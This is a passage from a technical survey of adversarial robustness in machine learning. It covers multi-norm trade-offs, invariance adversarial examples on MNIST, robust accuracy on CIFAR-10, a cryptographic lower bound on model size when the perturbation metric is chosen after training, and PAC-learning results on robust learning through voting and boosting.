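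The first attacker can shift the weak coordinates of class $+1$ from mean $\eta$ to $-\eta$ and leave $x_0$ alone. The second can reverse the sign of $x_0$ in class $-1$ and leave the weak coordinates alone. The two attacked classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier's error on class $+1$ under the first attack and its error on class $-1$ under the second add up to at least 1. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so the four errors average at least one half. A classifier can resist the first attacker by using only $x_0$, or the second by adding up the weak coordinates, but the two defences use different parts of the input.

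Tramèr and Boneh also measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10, with an infinity-norm budget of 4/255 and a 1-norm budget of about 7.8. A network trained only against the infinity-norm attack classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack, and one trained only against the 1-norm attack classified 66.2% correctly under that one. If the two goals did not conflict, a single network could reach 66.2% against an attacker who can choose either attack. Against that attacker, a network trained on whichever attack was more effective for each image reached 61.1%, and the network trained only against the infinity norm reached 16.4%.

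On MNIST, the best network trained against three norms reached only about 50% robust accuracy. One reason was the thresholding that works so well in the Bernoulli model. A network that ignores pixel values below 0.3 is safe from small changes to every pixel, but an attacker bounded in either of the other two norms can push a few pixels past the threshold. Below the threshold the output doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and the gradient-based attacks used in training miss these changes. The network appears robust until someone tests it with attacks that don't need gradients.

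An attacker can also mix the norms by using a fraction of one budget and the remaining fraction of the other on the same input. This does not help against a linear classifier, because the loss of margin is then a weighted average of the two separate losses and cannot exceed the larger one. Mixing lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained on both norms from 61.1% to only 58.0%. Mixing an infinity-norm attack with small rotations and shifts of the image lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%, for a network trained on those two attacks.

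Progress since 2019 has not removed the gap. In 2024, Enyi Jiang and Gagandeep Singh reported a CIFAR-10 accuracy of about 53% against the union of the 1-norm, Euclidean and infinity-norm balls, with larger perturbation budgets than Tramèr and Boneh used.

### When the ball contains another class

A more basic objection is that a classifier can be too robust, because the ball definition requires it to keep the original label even where the true class has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define an invariance adversarial example as an input altered within the budget so that its true class changes but the classifier's answer does not. Such an input counts as an error under the error-region definition but as a success under the corrupted-instance definition.

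These examples are altered MNIST digits. For each of 100 test images, a program found the closest training image of a different class, after small rotations and shifts, and moved the test image towards it as far as the infinity-norm budget allowed. One author also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

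| Attack on MNIST digits | Share of images with a new human label |
|---|---|
| Automated, budget 0.3 | 21% |
| Automated, budget 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, budget 0.3 | 26% |
| By hand, budget 0.4 | 88% |

One network provably keeps the correct label throughout the ball of radius 0.4 for 87% of test images. It agreed with the human labels on 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original image's label, which people no longer accept for many of these examples.

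Robust training made this problem worse. On the automatically generated examples with a budget of 0.3 that people gave a new label, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that budget never agreed with them. Across a series of networks, agreement fell as the training budget grew.

A network can achieve this excessive robustness without losing accuracy because the data set has gaps. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so images halfway between a 3 and a 5 are rare or absent, although people can label many of them. Ordinary test accuracy therefore does not reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such networks rely on features that predict the label in the data set but do not define it. For example, an 8 tends to contain more ink than other digits, and small changes to each pixel hardly affect the number of bright pixels. Training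 on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues show that a perfect one is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. Suppose that under some distance every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone with one labelled image per class could then classify every other image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest one.

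This matters less when the budget is small. The MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 and 32/255 can make people see a different object. Class changes should be much rarer at 8/255.

### Robust accuracy at the standard budgets

In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues reported robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 of about 71% at 8/255 in the infinity norm and about 85% at 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. They trained a separate network for each norm on large numbers of generated images, which fits the view of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning needs more data. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised the infinity-norm figure to about 74%. They also asked people to label attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near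 90% because some of these images no longer matched their original labels. If so, 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 is neither attainable nor desirable.

These figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, nobody can search a whole ball, so an image counts as safe if a set of strong attacks fails on it, even though a better attack may succeed.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the figures reflect how much of image space a network assigns to each class. For a class such as "cat", they consider all images that the network labels a cat with at least 90% confidence, including images that look like noise to a person. They find such images by starting from random noise and changing it until the network is confident. They then use the participation ratio to estimate how many dimensions the images spread over. This ratio is $(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2 / \sum_j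 \lambda_j^2$, where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal directions. It equals $k$ if the images vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the rest.

The ratio is about 10 for real photographs of one class, and about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network with 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change to the image is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower ratios, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250. When one network with 71% robust accuracy confidently labelled images as horses, dogs or deer, people could recognise some of them, but most of the others still looked like noise.

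On this account, a network with 71% robust accuracy is still far from seeing as people do, and attacks will keep working until its classes occupy as few dimensions as human ones. The evidence for a causal link is weaker than the evidence for the correlation. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the number of dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues derive the link between dimension and distance only for a simplified model in which each class is an ellipsoid. They also measure accuracy in the infinity norm and distance in the Euclidean norm, and the example with 901 coordinates shows that the same classifiers can rank in opposite orders under the two norms.

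## Robustness when the metric is chosen after training

A classifier built for one norm can fail under another, so a designer needs to know the right norm before training, but often nobody knows it. An attacker who wants to alter a photograph without a person noticing can change a few pixels, shift the whole image slightly or rotate it, and no single metric describes all these changes.

Döttling and colleagues ask what happens if the adversary picks the metric from a known class $\mathcal{C}$ after training. Let $h$ be the model, which is everything the learner stores, and $R_h$ the classifier that uses it. The two statements to compare are

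$$\forall \Delta \in \mathcal{C}\ \ \exists h:\ R_h \text{ is robust under } \Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists h\ \ \forall \Delta \in \mathcal{C}:\ R_h \text{ is robust under } \Delta.$$

They construct a task on which a small model is enough for the first statement but the second requires a very large one.

### Metrics that protect some of the features

An input in this task is a list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ of $n$ features, and each feature is a string rather than a single bit. A weighted Hamming metric gives every feature a positive weight and adds up the weights of the features that differ:

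$$\Delta_w(x, x') = \sum_{i\,:\,x_i \neq x'_i} w_i.$$

The total weight of the features the adversary changes must stay below 1. Döttling and colleagues use only two weights. A feature with weight 1 is protected, because changing it would bring the total to 1. A feature with weight $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of features, is open, and the adversary can change all the open features at once as long as at least one feature is protected.

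Each set $T$ of protected features defines a metric $\Delta_T$, whose ball around $x$ consists of every input that agrees with $x$ on $T$. The class $\mathcal{C}$ contains $\Delta_T$ for every $T$ of a fixed size $t > n/2$.

### Three features and three keys

The simplest version has three features and three secret keys. An input of class $b$ consists of three encryptions of the bit $b$, one under each key. Each metric in $\mathcal{C}$ protects two features and leaves the third open, so $\mathcal{C}$ has three metrics. The learner receives the keys directly, but they are so long that storing even one takes a lot of memory.

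Suppose the model can store only one key. If the learner knows the metric, it stores the key for a protected feature. The classifier decrypts that feature and is always right, since the adversary can't change it.

If the adversary picks the metric after training, the learner must choose which key to store without knowing the metric. Suppose it stores the first key. The adversary then picks the metric that allows changes to the first feature and replaces that feature with an encryption of the opposite bit. This is a perturbation of size 1/3, well within the budget. The other two features still encrypt the right class, but the classifier can't decrypt them, so it gives the wrong answer every time.

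A model with all three keys can be robust whichever metric is chosen. It decrypts all three features and takes a majority vote, and the adversary can change only one vote.

Two keys are an intermediate case. The table shows the highest accuracy a classifier can reach on attacked inputs if it makes no errors on unaltered inputs and the adversary picks the worst metric for it.

| Keys in the model | Metric known during training | Metric revealed with each input | Metric never revealed |
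|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At least one of the two stored keys belongs to a protected feature. A classifier that is given the metric along with the input can use that key. Without the metric, it can detect that its two decrypted bits disagree but can only guess which is correct.

### Keys that cannot be shortened

The full construction has $n$ features and $n$ keys of $\ell$ bits each. With ordinary 256-bit keys the result would be vacuous, because a model could store 10,000 of them in about 320 kilobytes. Longer keys alone don't solve this, because if decryption used only a 256-bit summary of each key, the model could store the summaries. Ordinary security isn't enough either, because it doesn't cover an opponent who holds part of the secret key, and the learner here has seen all the keys.

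Döttling and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, key-knowledge security. If an efficient algorithm can use stored information about a key to tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 noticeably better than by guessing, then another efficient algorithm, the extractor, can recover the entire key from that information. The keys are random strings, so no one can compress them.

They build such a scheme from standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the hardness of learning with errors. The secret key is essentially a random string of $\ell$ bits, and the public key contains a short hash of it. Only someone who holds a string with that hash can decrypt the message. Finding a second string with the same hash is infeasible, so the extractor must recover the original. Public keys and encrypted bits stay short however large $\ell$ is, so the inputs are small. The adversary can also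 produce inputs of either class from the public keys alone.

### How the adversary finds the keys

The adversary does not know which keys the model contains, but it can query the classifier. It works through the features in order:

1. It generates many fresh inputs and estimates how often the classifier is right.
2. It generates inputs in which the first feature encrypts the opposite class, and estimates the accuracy again.
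3. If the accuracy has hardly changed, it keeps this alteration in all later tests. If the accuracy has changed, it undoes the alteration and marks the feature as sensitive.
4. It repeats the test for the second feature, and so on up to the $n$-th.

At the end, the test inputs for class $b$ encrypt $b$ only in the sensitive features and the opposite bit everywhere else. The classifier still answers $b$ almost as often as it did at the start. The adversary now takes a genuine input of the other class and replaces its sensitive features with fresh encryptions of $b$. The altered input has the same distribution as the test inputs, so the classifier answers $b$. Finally, the adversary picks a metric that leaves all the sensitive features open. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix replaces the features that the classifier ignores instead, which would not fool it. The outline in the main text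 has the right version.)

The alterations have to accumulate because testing each feature separately can miss sensitive ones. For example, changing any one feature doesn't change a majority vote over three keys, so separate tests would find nothing. In the cumulative procedure, the first feature appears insensitive and stays altered, after which altering either the second or the third changes the answer. The adversary therefore finds two sensitive features, but a metric that protects two of the three leaves only one to change, so the attack fails, as it should against a robust classifier.

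It remains to show that a small model cannot be sensitive to many features. If the classifier is sensitive to feature $i$, anyone can use it to tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 under the $i$-th key, by inserting the unknown encryption in position $i$ of a test input. By key-knowledge security, the extractor can then recover the whole $i$-th key from the model. A classifier sensitive to $k+1$ features thus yields $(k+1)\ell$ random bits. But a model of $s$ bits can take only $2^s$ values, so it determines a random string of $s + \lambda$ bits with probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$, where the security parameter $\lambda$ sets how hard the encryption is to break. So, except with negligible probability, a model of at most $(k+1)\ell - \lambda$ bits is sensitive to at most $k$ features. If the metrics leave $k$ features open, the attack succeeds.

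The attack is efficient only in that it runs in polynomial time. The small changes in accuracy can add up over all $n = 10^4$ features, and the proof works only if their sum stays small. Limiting the sum to 0.05 requires estimating each accuracy to within about $10^{-6}$. By the paper's formula with $\lambda = 10^3$, this takes $10^{15}$ queries per estimate and about $2 \times 10^{19}$ in total.

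### The sizes in the theorem

Döttling and colleagues illustrate the theorem with $n = 10^4$ features, keys of $\ell = 10^{10}$ bits, $\lambda = 10^3$ and $k = n/4$. They conclude that no model smaller than $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ is robust under a metric chosen later. This is an arithmetic slip, because $k\ell = 2{,}500 \times 10^{10} = 2.5 \times 10^{13}$. The theorem itself does not use $k$ and gives the bound as $\tfrac{n}{2}\ell = 5 \times 10^{13}$. The $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ figure applies to a metric that leaves 2,500 features open, and the $5 \times 10^{13}$ figure to one that leaves nearly half of them open.

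The table assumes that 5,001 features are protected and 4,999 are open.

| What the model stores | Size in bits | Storage | Robust under a metric chosen later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | $10^{10}$ | 1.25 GB | no |
| 5,000 keys | $5 \times 10^{13}$ | 6.25 TB | weakly |
| All 10,000 keys | $10^{14}$ | 12.5 TB | strongly |

The theorem rules out even weak robustness for every model at least $\lambda$ bits smaller than 5,000 keys. In weak robustness, the adversary has to make altered inputs of one class look like genuine inputs of the other. The bound is almost exact, because a model with 5,000 keys always holds at least one protected key. Such a model can answer $b$ if all its decrypted bits equal $b$, and toss a coin if they disagree. It is then always right on genuine inputs, and an adversary can make it give the wrong answer at most half the time. Strong robustness takes about twice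 as many keys, because a majority vote needs 9,999 keys to outnumber 4,999 altered features.

### What the result depends on

The theorem depends on the bound on model size. Without it, a learner could store all its training data in the model, and the classifier could train a robust model once it is given the metric. Döttling and colleagues mention this strategy and exclude it by limiting the model's size, on the grounds that practitioners want small models anyway. They interpret their theorem as showing that the only workable strategy is essentially to put the entire training data into the model.

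That reading fits the version in which the learner receives the keys directly. In the version with examples, every input also includes one point on a secret polynomial whose coefficients encode the keys, and a learner with enough points can reconstruct the polynomial. Each point supplies 1,000 bits, so recovering all $10^{14}$ bits takes $10^{11}$ examples. Each example has about $10^7$ bits, so the training set is about $10^{18}$ bits, or 125 petabytes. Even the model that stores every key compresses the training set by a factor of about 10,000.

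The lower bound also does not depend on the adversary choosing the metric after training. An input lies in the ball of some metric in $\mathcal{C}$ exactly when it differs from $x$ in at most $n - t$ features, so the union of the balls is the unweighted Hamming ball of radius $n - t$. The attack stays inside this ball, so the same bound holds even if the learner knows before training that the metric is Hamming distance with a budget of $n - t$. Knowing $T$ in advance makes the problem easier because the learner then has to cover only a small part of the union.

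Another limitation is that the task is cryptographic. Each feature is enough to determine the class, but being able to read one feature doesn't help in reading another, and the ability to read each one takes a gigabyte to store. Image features are unlikely to behave like this. The layers of a neural network that detect edges help it recognize both ears and wheels, so a second feature usually takes much less storage than the first. The theorem proves that compactness and robustness under an uncertain metric can conflict, but not that they do for photographs.

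### Weighted norm balls

The metrics in $\mathcal{C}$ are neither the infinity norm nor the Euclidean norm, but the construction carries over to weighted versions of both. Write every encrypted feature as a string of bits and let the adversary change each bit by a fraction. The weighted infinity norm allows every change $z$ with

$$\max_i w_i |z_i| < 1,$$

which describes a box with different side lengths in different directions. Give the bits of protected features weight 2.5 and those of open features weight 0.9. The adversary can then change a protected bit by less than 0.4, which rounding undoes, and can flip every open bit completely. A classifier that rounds before it decrypts is robust in the same cases as before, and the attack on small models still works because its altered inputs are ordinary bit strings.

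Under the weighted Euclidean norm, the ball is an ellipsoid. With 4,999 open features of 1,000 bits each, flipping every open bit moves the input a Euclidean distance of about 2,236. A weight of 1/2,240 on the open bits keeps this change inside the ball, and a weight of 2 on the protected bits keeps changes to them below 0.5. The ellipsoid is thousands of times longer in the open directions than in the protected ones.

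The large gap in model size does not arise when the choice is between a few ordinary norm balls. The construction of Döttling and colleagues needs a number of metrics that grows exponentially with $n$. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains only the infinity-norm and Euclidean balls, the learner can train one model for each and store both, which at most doubles the size, provided that the classifier is told which ball applies. If it isn't, the obstacle may be something other than size, since for some tasks and pairs of norms, no classifier of any size is robust to both.

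In simple numerical tasks, uncertainty about the metric's weights reduces accuracy rather than increasing the memory needed. Suppose that two equally common classes have means $\pm(2, 2, 2)$ and independent noise of standard deviation 1, and that the adversary can shift only one coordinate, by 3. A learner that knows which coordinate the adversary can shift ignores it and has a robust error of 0.2%. If the adversary can instead shift one of the coordinates that this classifier uses, the error rises to 24%. A classifier that weights all three coordinates equally stores only three numbers and has a robust error of 4.2% whichever coordinate the adversary picks, about 18 times the error of the learner with advance knowledge.

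### Learning with an uncertain perturbation set

Later work in learning theory puts no limit on the model and studies what a learner can achieve from examples. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023), the learner knows a class of rules for assigning a perturbation set $U(x)$ to each input, but doesn't know which rule in the class is the true one. Unlike the metric of Döttling and colleagues, the true rule is fixed before training and does not depend on the model. But ordinary training examples are unperturbed and do not reveal the true rule, so the learner has to prepare for every rule that fits them.

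An unknown radius is the easiest case. Balls of different radii in the same norm are nested, so robustness on a large ball implies robustness on every smaller one. The learner can look for the largest radius at which some available classifier makes no robust errors on the training examples, and train for that radius. Lechner and colleagues prove that this works for every set of classifiers with finite VC dimension $d$, if one of them has robust error 0 under the true perturbation rule. Their proof combines many such classifiers, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $d \cdot 2^d$. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) shows that when the learner knows the perturbation sets, robust learning needs only as many examples as ordinary learning, up to constant factors, in the worst case over all distributions.

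The requirement of a perfectly robust classifier is necessary. In a counterexample from the paper, a quarter of the inputs are at a point of class 1 and the rest at a point of class 0. Between them is a third point, which never occurs in the data. Under one rule only class 1 can reach it, and under the other both classes can. The learner has to choose a label for the middle point:

| Label of the middle point | Robust error if only class 1 can reach it | Robust error if both classes can |
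|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The best label depends on which rule applies, and the examples look the same under both. The larger rule contains the smaller one, but every classifier makes errors under the larger rule, and the best classifier for the larger rule is not the best for the smaller one.

If the norm is uncertain as well as the radius, the balls are no longer nested, and learning from examples alone can fail even when a perfectly robust classifier exists. Lechner and colleagues show this with inputs on a line, half at −3 in class 1 and half at 3 in class 0. Under one perturbation rule, inputs on the left can move by almost 4 and inputs on the right by almost 2, so a threshold near 1 is perfect. The other rule swaps the two distances, so the threshold must be near −1. No threshold works for both rules, and the wrong one fails on half the inputs.

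One solution is to let the classifier abstain. Lechner and colleagues count an abstention as an error on a genuine input but not on a perturbed one. On the line, the learner trains one threshold for each rule and answers only where the two thresholds give the same label. It outputs 1 below −1 and 0 above 1, and abstains in between. The adversary cannot cause a wrong answer under either rule, and the classifier still labels the genuine inputs at −3 and 3 correctly. Lechner and colleagues extend this method to any finite number of nested families, which covers balls of unknown radius in one of four norms.

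For some sets of classifiers, including thresholds on a line, the learner needs no information about the perturbations. It answers only where every classifier that fits the training examples agrees, which on the line means abstaining everywhere between −3 and 3. The guarantee holds for every perturbation rule under which some threshold is perfectly robust, but an attacker who moves an input even slightly towards the middle can always trigger an abstention. Whether abstaining counts as a successful defence depends on the application, since a spam filter can pass a doubtful message to a person but a car has to keep driving.

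Abstention also helps on the encrypted task, where it roughly halves the number of keys needed compared with a majority vote. A classifier with 5,000 of the 10,000 keys never gives a wrong answer under any of the metrics if it abstains whenever its decrypted bits disagree. Fewer keys would not be enough, because the adversary could then change every feature the classifier can read.

Other work gives the learner more information or weakens the guarantee. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies learners that know nothing about the perturbation set but can query an attacker during training. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) calls the focus on a single perturbation type a major drawback, because a learner cannot realistically know the type. In learning with tolerance, the learner must be robust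 on one set but competes only with the best classifier for a slightly larger one, so the exact boundary matters less. This helps if the radius is slightly wrong, but not if the learner prepared for changes to single pixels and the attacker rotates the image.

A learner can also estimate the perturbation set from data. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) describes a method for changes that have no convenient formula. It trains a generative network on examples of perturbed data, and the network's possible outputs for an image serve as that image's perturbation set. Classifiers trained against these sets became more robust to the corruptions the network had learned. However, the learned set reflects the kinds of change in the training data, so a new kind that an attacker thinks of later is still outside it.

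## Learning robustly with different kinds of access to the ball

Even a learner that knows exactly how an attacker can change each input must use a finite number of clean examples to find a classifier that is correct on the whole perturbation set $U(x)$ of an unseen input $x$. In the worst case, the number of examples needed does not depend on whether $U(x)$ is a ball or any other set. But the computing time depends heavily on what the learner can find out about $U(x)$ and how.

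### Why the learner may have to leave the class

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters, meaning it can label them in every possible way. Threshold classifiers on a line, which output 1 to the right of a cutoff and 0 to the left, have VC dimension 1, because none of them can label the left point of a pair 1 and the right point 0. Linear classifiers with $p$ weights and a constant term have VC dimension $p + 1$.

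If a class has VC dimension $d$ and contains a perfect classifier, ordinary learning to error $\delta$ with failure probability $\eta$ takes on the order of $(d + \ln(1/\eta))/\delta$ examples. Picking any classifier in the class that fits the examples is nearly optimal. The robust analogue, robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), picks a classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on the training examples. Adversarial training approximates RERM in practice.

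In 2019, Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved that RERM, like every other proper learner (one that must output a classifier from the class), can fail even when the class has VC dimension 1. A small version of their construction has 300 inputs, all of class 1, with large perturbation sets that do not overlap. For each choice of 100 of these inputs, the class contains one classifier, which outputs 0 at a single point in each chosen input's perturbation set and 1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output 0 at the same point, so the class shatters no pair of points.

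Suppose one of these classifiers is picked at random, and the data are uniform on the 200 inputs where it has no private point. After 100 examples, a proper learner can find a classifier that is robustly right on all of them. The learner's classifier has 100 vulnerable inputs among the unseen ones, and at least half of the unseen inputs occur in the data. On average, at least 50 of the 200 inputs in the data are therefore vulnerable, so the expected robust error is at least 1/4. For any number of examples, a larger version of this construction makes proper learners fail.

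An improper learner, which may output a classifier outside the class, avoids this difficulty. The majority vote of any three different classifiers in the class outputs 1 everywhere, because no point is private to two of them. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed more generally that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable under every perturbation map by an improper learner that outputs a majority vote of classifiers from the class.

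Their bound on the number of examples grew with $d \cdot d^*$, where $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every possible combination of answers occurs on some input. The dual dimension equals $d$ for some natural classes, but it can be as large as $2^{d+1} - 1$, which is 2,047 for $d = 10$.

### As few examples as ordinary learning

Two papers from 2026 remove the factor $d^*$. The more general result is in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, which appeared in September. For every class of VC dimension $d$, every perturbation map and every distribution, its learner uses $m$ examples to find a classifier with robust error at most

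$$R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d + \ln(1/\eta))}{m}} + \frac{d + \ln(1/\eta)}{m}\right)$$

with probability at least $1 - \eta$. Here $R^*$ is the lowest robust error in the class and $C$ is a universal constant. If $R^* = 0$, the learner needs on the order of $(d + \ln(1/\eta))/\delta$ examples for a robust error of $\delta$, the same as for ordinary learning. If $R^*$ is positive, an excess error of $\delta$ takes at most on the order of $(d + \ln(1/\eta))/\delta^2$ examples. Ordinary learning is the special case $U(x) = \{x\}$, so its known lower bounds show that no learner can improve on these rates for every perturbation map.

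The learner runs RERM on each of the $2^m$ subsets of the training examples and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. The paper calls this binomial bagging because the size of a random subset is binomially distributed. To see why it works when $R^* = 0$, leave out each example $(x_i, y_i)$ in turn. Call the example hard if the majority vote of the classifiers trained without it is wrong at some point $z_i$ in $U(x_i)$. Let $q$ be the number of hard examples, and fix one such $z_i$ for each of them.

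1. Half of all subsets omit example $i$, and at least half of the classifiers trained on these err at $z_i$. So at least a quarter of all $2^m$ classifiers err at $z_i$.
2. The average classifier therefore errs on at least $q/4$ of the fixed points. This is possible only if at least 1/16 of the classifiers err on $q/5$ or more of them.
3. By a standard lemma of Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah, a class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns of errors on $q \geq d$ points. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least $2^m / \bigl(16\,(eq/d)^d\bigr)$ subsets.
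4. A classifier trained on example $i$ is right on all of $U(x_i)$, including $z_i$. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit the same $q/5$ or more examples, and there are at most $2^{m - q/5}$ such subsets.

Steps 3 and 4 give $2^{q/5} \leq 16\,(eq/d)^d$, which is false for $q > 60d$, so at most $60d$ of the $m$ examples are hard. The expected robust error after training on $m - 1$ examples is therefore at most $60d/m$. For $d = 10$, this bound reaches 1% at $m = 60{,}000$. The argument uses the perturbation sets only to choose the points $z_i$. The rest concerns ordinary errors on $q$ points, so $U(x)$ can be a ball, a short list or an infinite set of some other shape.

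The learner takes a further vote over classifiers trained on the first $t$ examples, for many values of $t$, which turns the bound on the average into one that holds with high probability. If $R^*$ is positive, a simple majority is too crude, so the learner keeps the share of votes for each class and uses held-out examples to decide how large a share should count as a 1.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) had reached the bound for $R^* = 0$ slightly earlier by a different proof. Its learner trains RERM classifiers on random resamples of the data instead of on all subsets. A single RERM classifier may remain likely to err somewhere in $U(x)$ however many examples it is trained on. But for most inputs $x$, it becomes unlikely to err at any one fixed point of $U(x)$, and a vote over many such classifiers is then right on all of $U(x)$. In the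 example with private points, every classifier has vulnerable inputs, but no point fools two classifiers.

Both papers are preprints. Two independent proofs are good evidence for the case $R^* = 0$, and the counting argument above is short enough to check by hand. The case $R^* > 0$ has had less scrutiny, and part of its proof relies on a lemma from another preprint of August 2026. According to the September paper, its main technical ideas emerged from a long exchange between its authors and two AI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. The authors take responsibility for the content.

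The theorem is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues, who found a task with normal distributions where robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning. Ordinary learning needs only one example on their task because the distribution is so favourable. The theorem instead compares worst cases over all distributions, and for linear classifiers in $p$ dimensions, ordinary learning already needs on the order of $p$ examples in the worst case. Robust learning on their task needs only about $\sqrt{p}$, well below $p$.

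### What voting costs

Running RERM on all $2^m$ subsets is infeasible, but a random selection of on the order of $d^*$ subsets gives nearly the same vote, and the RERM calls can run in parallel. Montasser proved that a learner that knows the class only through the classifiers RERM returns cannot, in general, succeed with fewer calls. For every $d$ and every number of examples, there are classes with $d^* = 2^{d+1} - 1$ on which a learner that makes at most $d^* - 1$ calls has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. With so few calls, there is always a pair of points that the perfect classifier labels differently, while each returned classifier gives both points the same label. The learner then cannot tell which point has which label. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote of three classifiers is enough for the optimal rate.

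In some classes, such as thresholds on a line, the learner can output the majority vote and remain proper, because the majority vote of several thresholds is the threshold at their median. More generally, the projection number of a class is the smallest $k \geq 2$ such that, for any finite collection of classifiers in the class, some classifier in the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a share $1/k$ of them dissent. For thresholds, $k = 2$. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* gives a proper robust learner that needs on the order of $(k d \ln k + \ln(1/\eta))/\delta$ examples if $R^* = 0$. The full class with private points has no finite $k$, because a vote of many of its classifiers is nearly unanimous for 1 everywhere, but the constant classifier 1 is not in the class.

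All these bounds count RERM as a single step. In practice it requires a search over both the classifiers and the perturbation sets, and no efficient algorithm can do this search on the tasks of Degwekar and colleagues. The remaining question is what a learner needs to know about $U(x)$ to carry it out.

### Oracles for the data and oracles for the perturbations

| Oracle | What the learner submits | What it gets back |
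|---|---|---|
| Sampling oracle | a class $b$ | a fresh random input from $D_b$ |
| Perturbation sampler | an input $x$ and a function $E$ | a random point $z$ of $U(x)$, with weight $e^{E(z)}$, and the total weight of $U(x)$ |
| Perfect attack oracle | a classifier and a labelled example $(x, y)$ | a point of $U(x)$ where the classifier does not answer $y$, or confirmation that there is none |
| Local membership query | a point near a training example | the true class of that point |
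| Local equivalence query | a classifier and a training example | a nearby point where the classifier and the true labelling differ, or confirmation that there is none |

The sampling oracle and the perturbation sampler both return random points. The sampling oracle draws new inputs from the data, which show what each class looks like, while the perturbation sampler returns an altered version of an input the learner already has. With one photograph and unlimited calls to the perturbation sampler, a learner could find out everything about the altered versions of that photograph but nothing about any other. Degwekar and colleagues let the adversary's algorithm P call the sampling oracle, whereas the perturbation sampler helps a learner prepare for an adversary.

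### Building a robust learner from an ordinary one

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) ask in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* whether black-box access to an ordinary learner is enough for robust learning. They assume that some classifier in the class has robust error 0 and that every $U(x)$ has at most $|U|$ points. Their algorithm adds every perturbed version of every training example to the training set, with the original label. It then uses boosting, which calls the ordinary learner repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the points that earlier classifiers got wrong, and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

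Boosting fits $N$ points after on the order of $\ln N$ rounds, so the vote soon makes no robust errors on the training set. A second layer of boosting around this procedure extends the result to new inputs. In total, the method calls the ordinary learner on the order of $(\ln m + \ln |U|)^2$ times, and the number of examples it needs does not depend on $|U|$.

The logarithm can still be large. For an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255 in the infinity norm, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 levels, so the ball contains up to $17^{3072} \approx 10^{3780}$ images. With 50,000 training images and the paper's constant of 112, a single layer of boosting takes about 976,000 calls, each of which trains a classifier.

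Montasser and colleagues proved that some dependence on $\ln |U|$ is unavoidable. For some perturbation maps, every such algorithm needs at least $\ln |U| / \ln(2/\delta)$ calls to some ordinary learner with error $\delta$, even if the algorithm is given $U$ in full. The proof uses an ordinary learner that does no more than its guarantee requires. Each call corrects all but a fraction $\delta/2$ of the points that earlier classifiers mislabeled. After $T$ calls, about $(\delta/2)^T |U|$ points per perturbation set are still mislabeled, and the algorithm fails unless this number is below 1. For $\delta = 0.01$ and sets of $10^{3780}$ points, that takes more than 1,600 calls. The bound applies to calls to the ordinary learner, not to the perturbation sampler.

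### The perturbation sampler

Boosting only needs random points with the right weights, so the perturbation sampler removes the need for a list of $10^{3780}$ images, which would be impossible to store. The learner sets $E(z)$ to a negative constant times the number of earlier classifiers that label $z$ correctly. With the paper's constants, each correct classification reduces the weight of $z$ by about 12%. To draw a point, the learner first picks a training example with probability proportional to the total weight of its perturbation set, so the sampler has to return that total. The learner then uses the sampler to draw a point $z$ from the set.

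The choice of $E$ determines how hard the sampler is to build. If $E$ is constant, the sampler draws uniformly from $U(x)$. When $U(x)$ is a cube, this only requires shifting each coordinate independently at random. However, uniform samples can easily miss the points that matter, as in the earlier example of an image close to a flat boundary.

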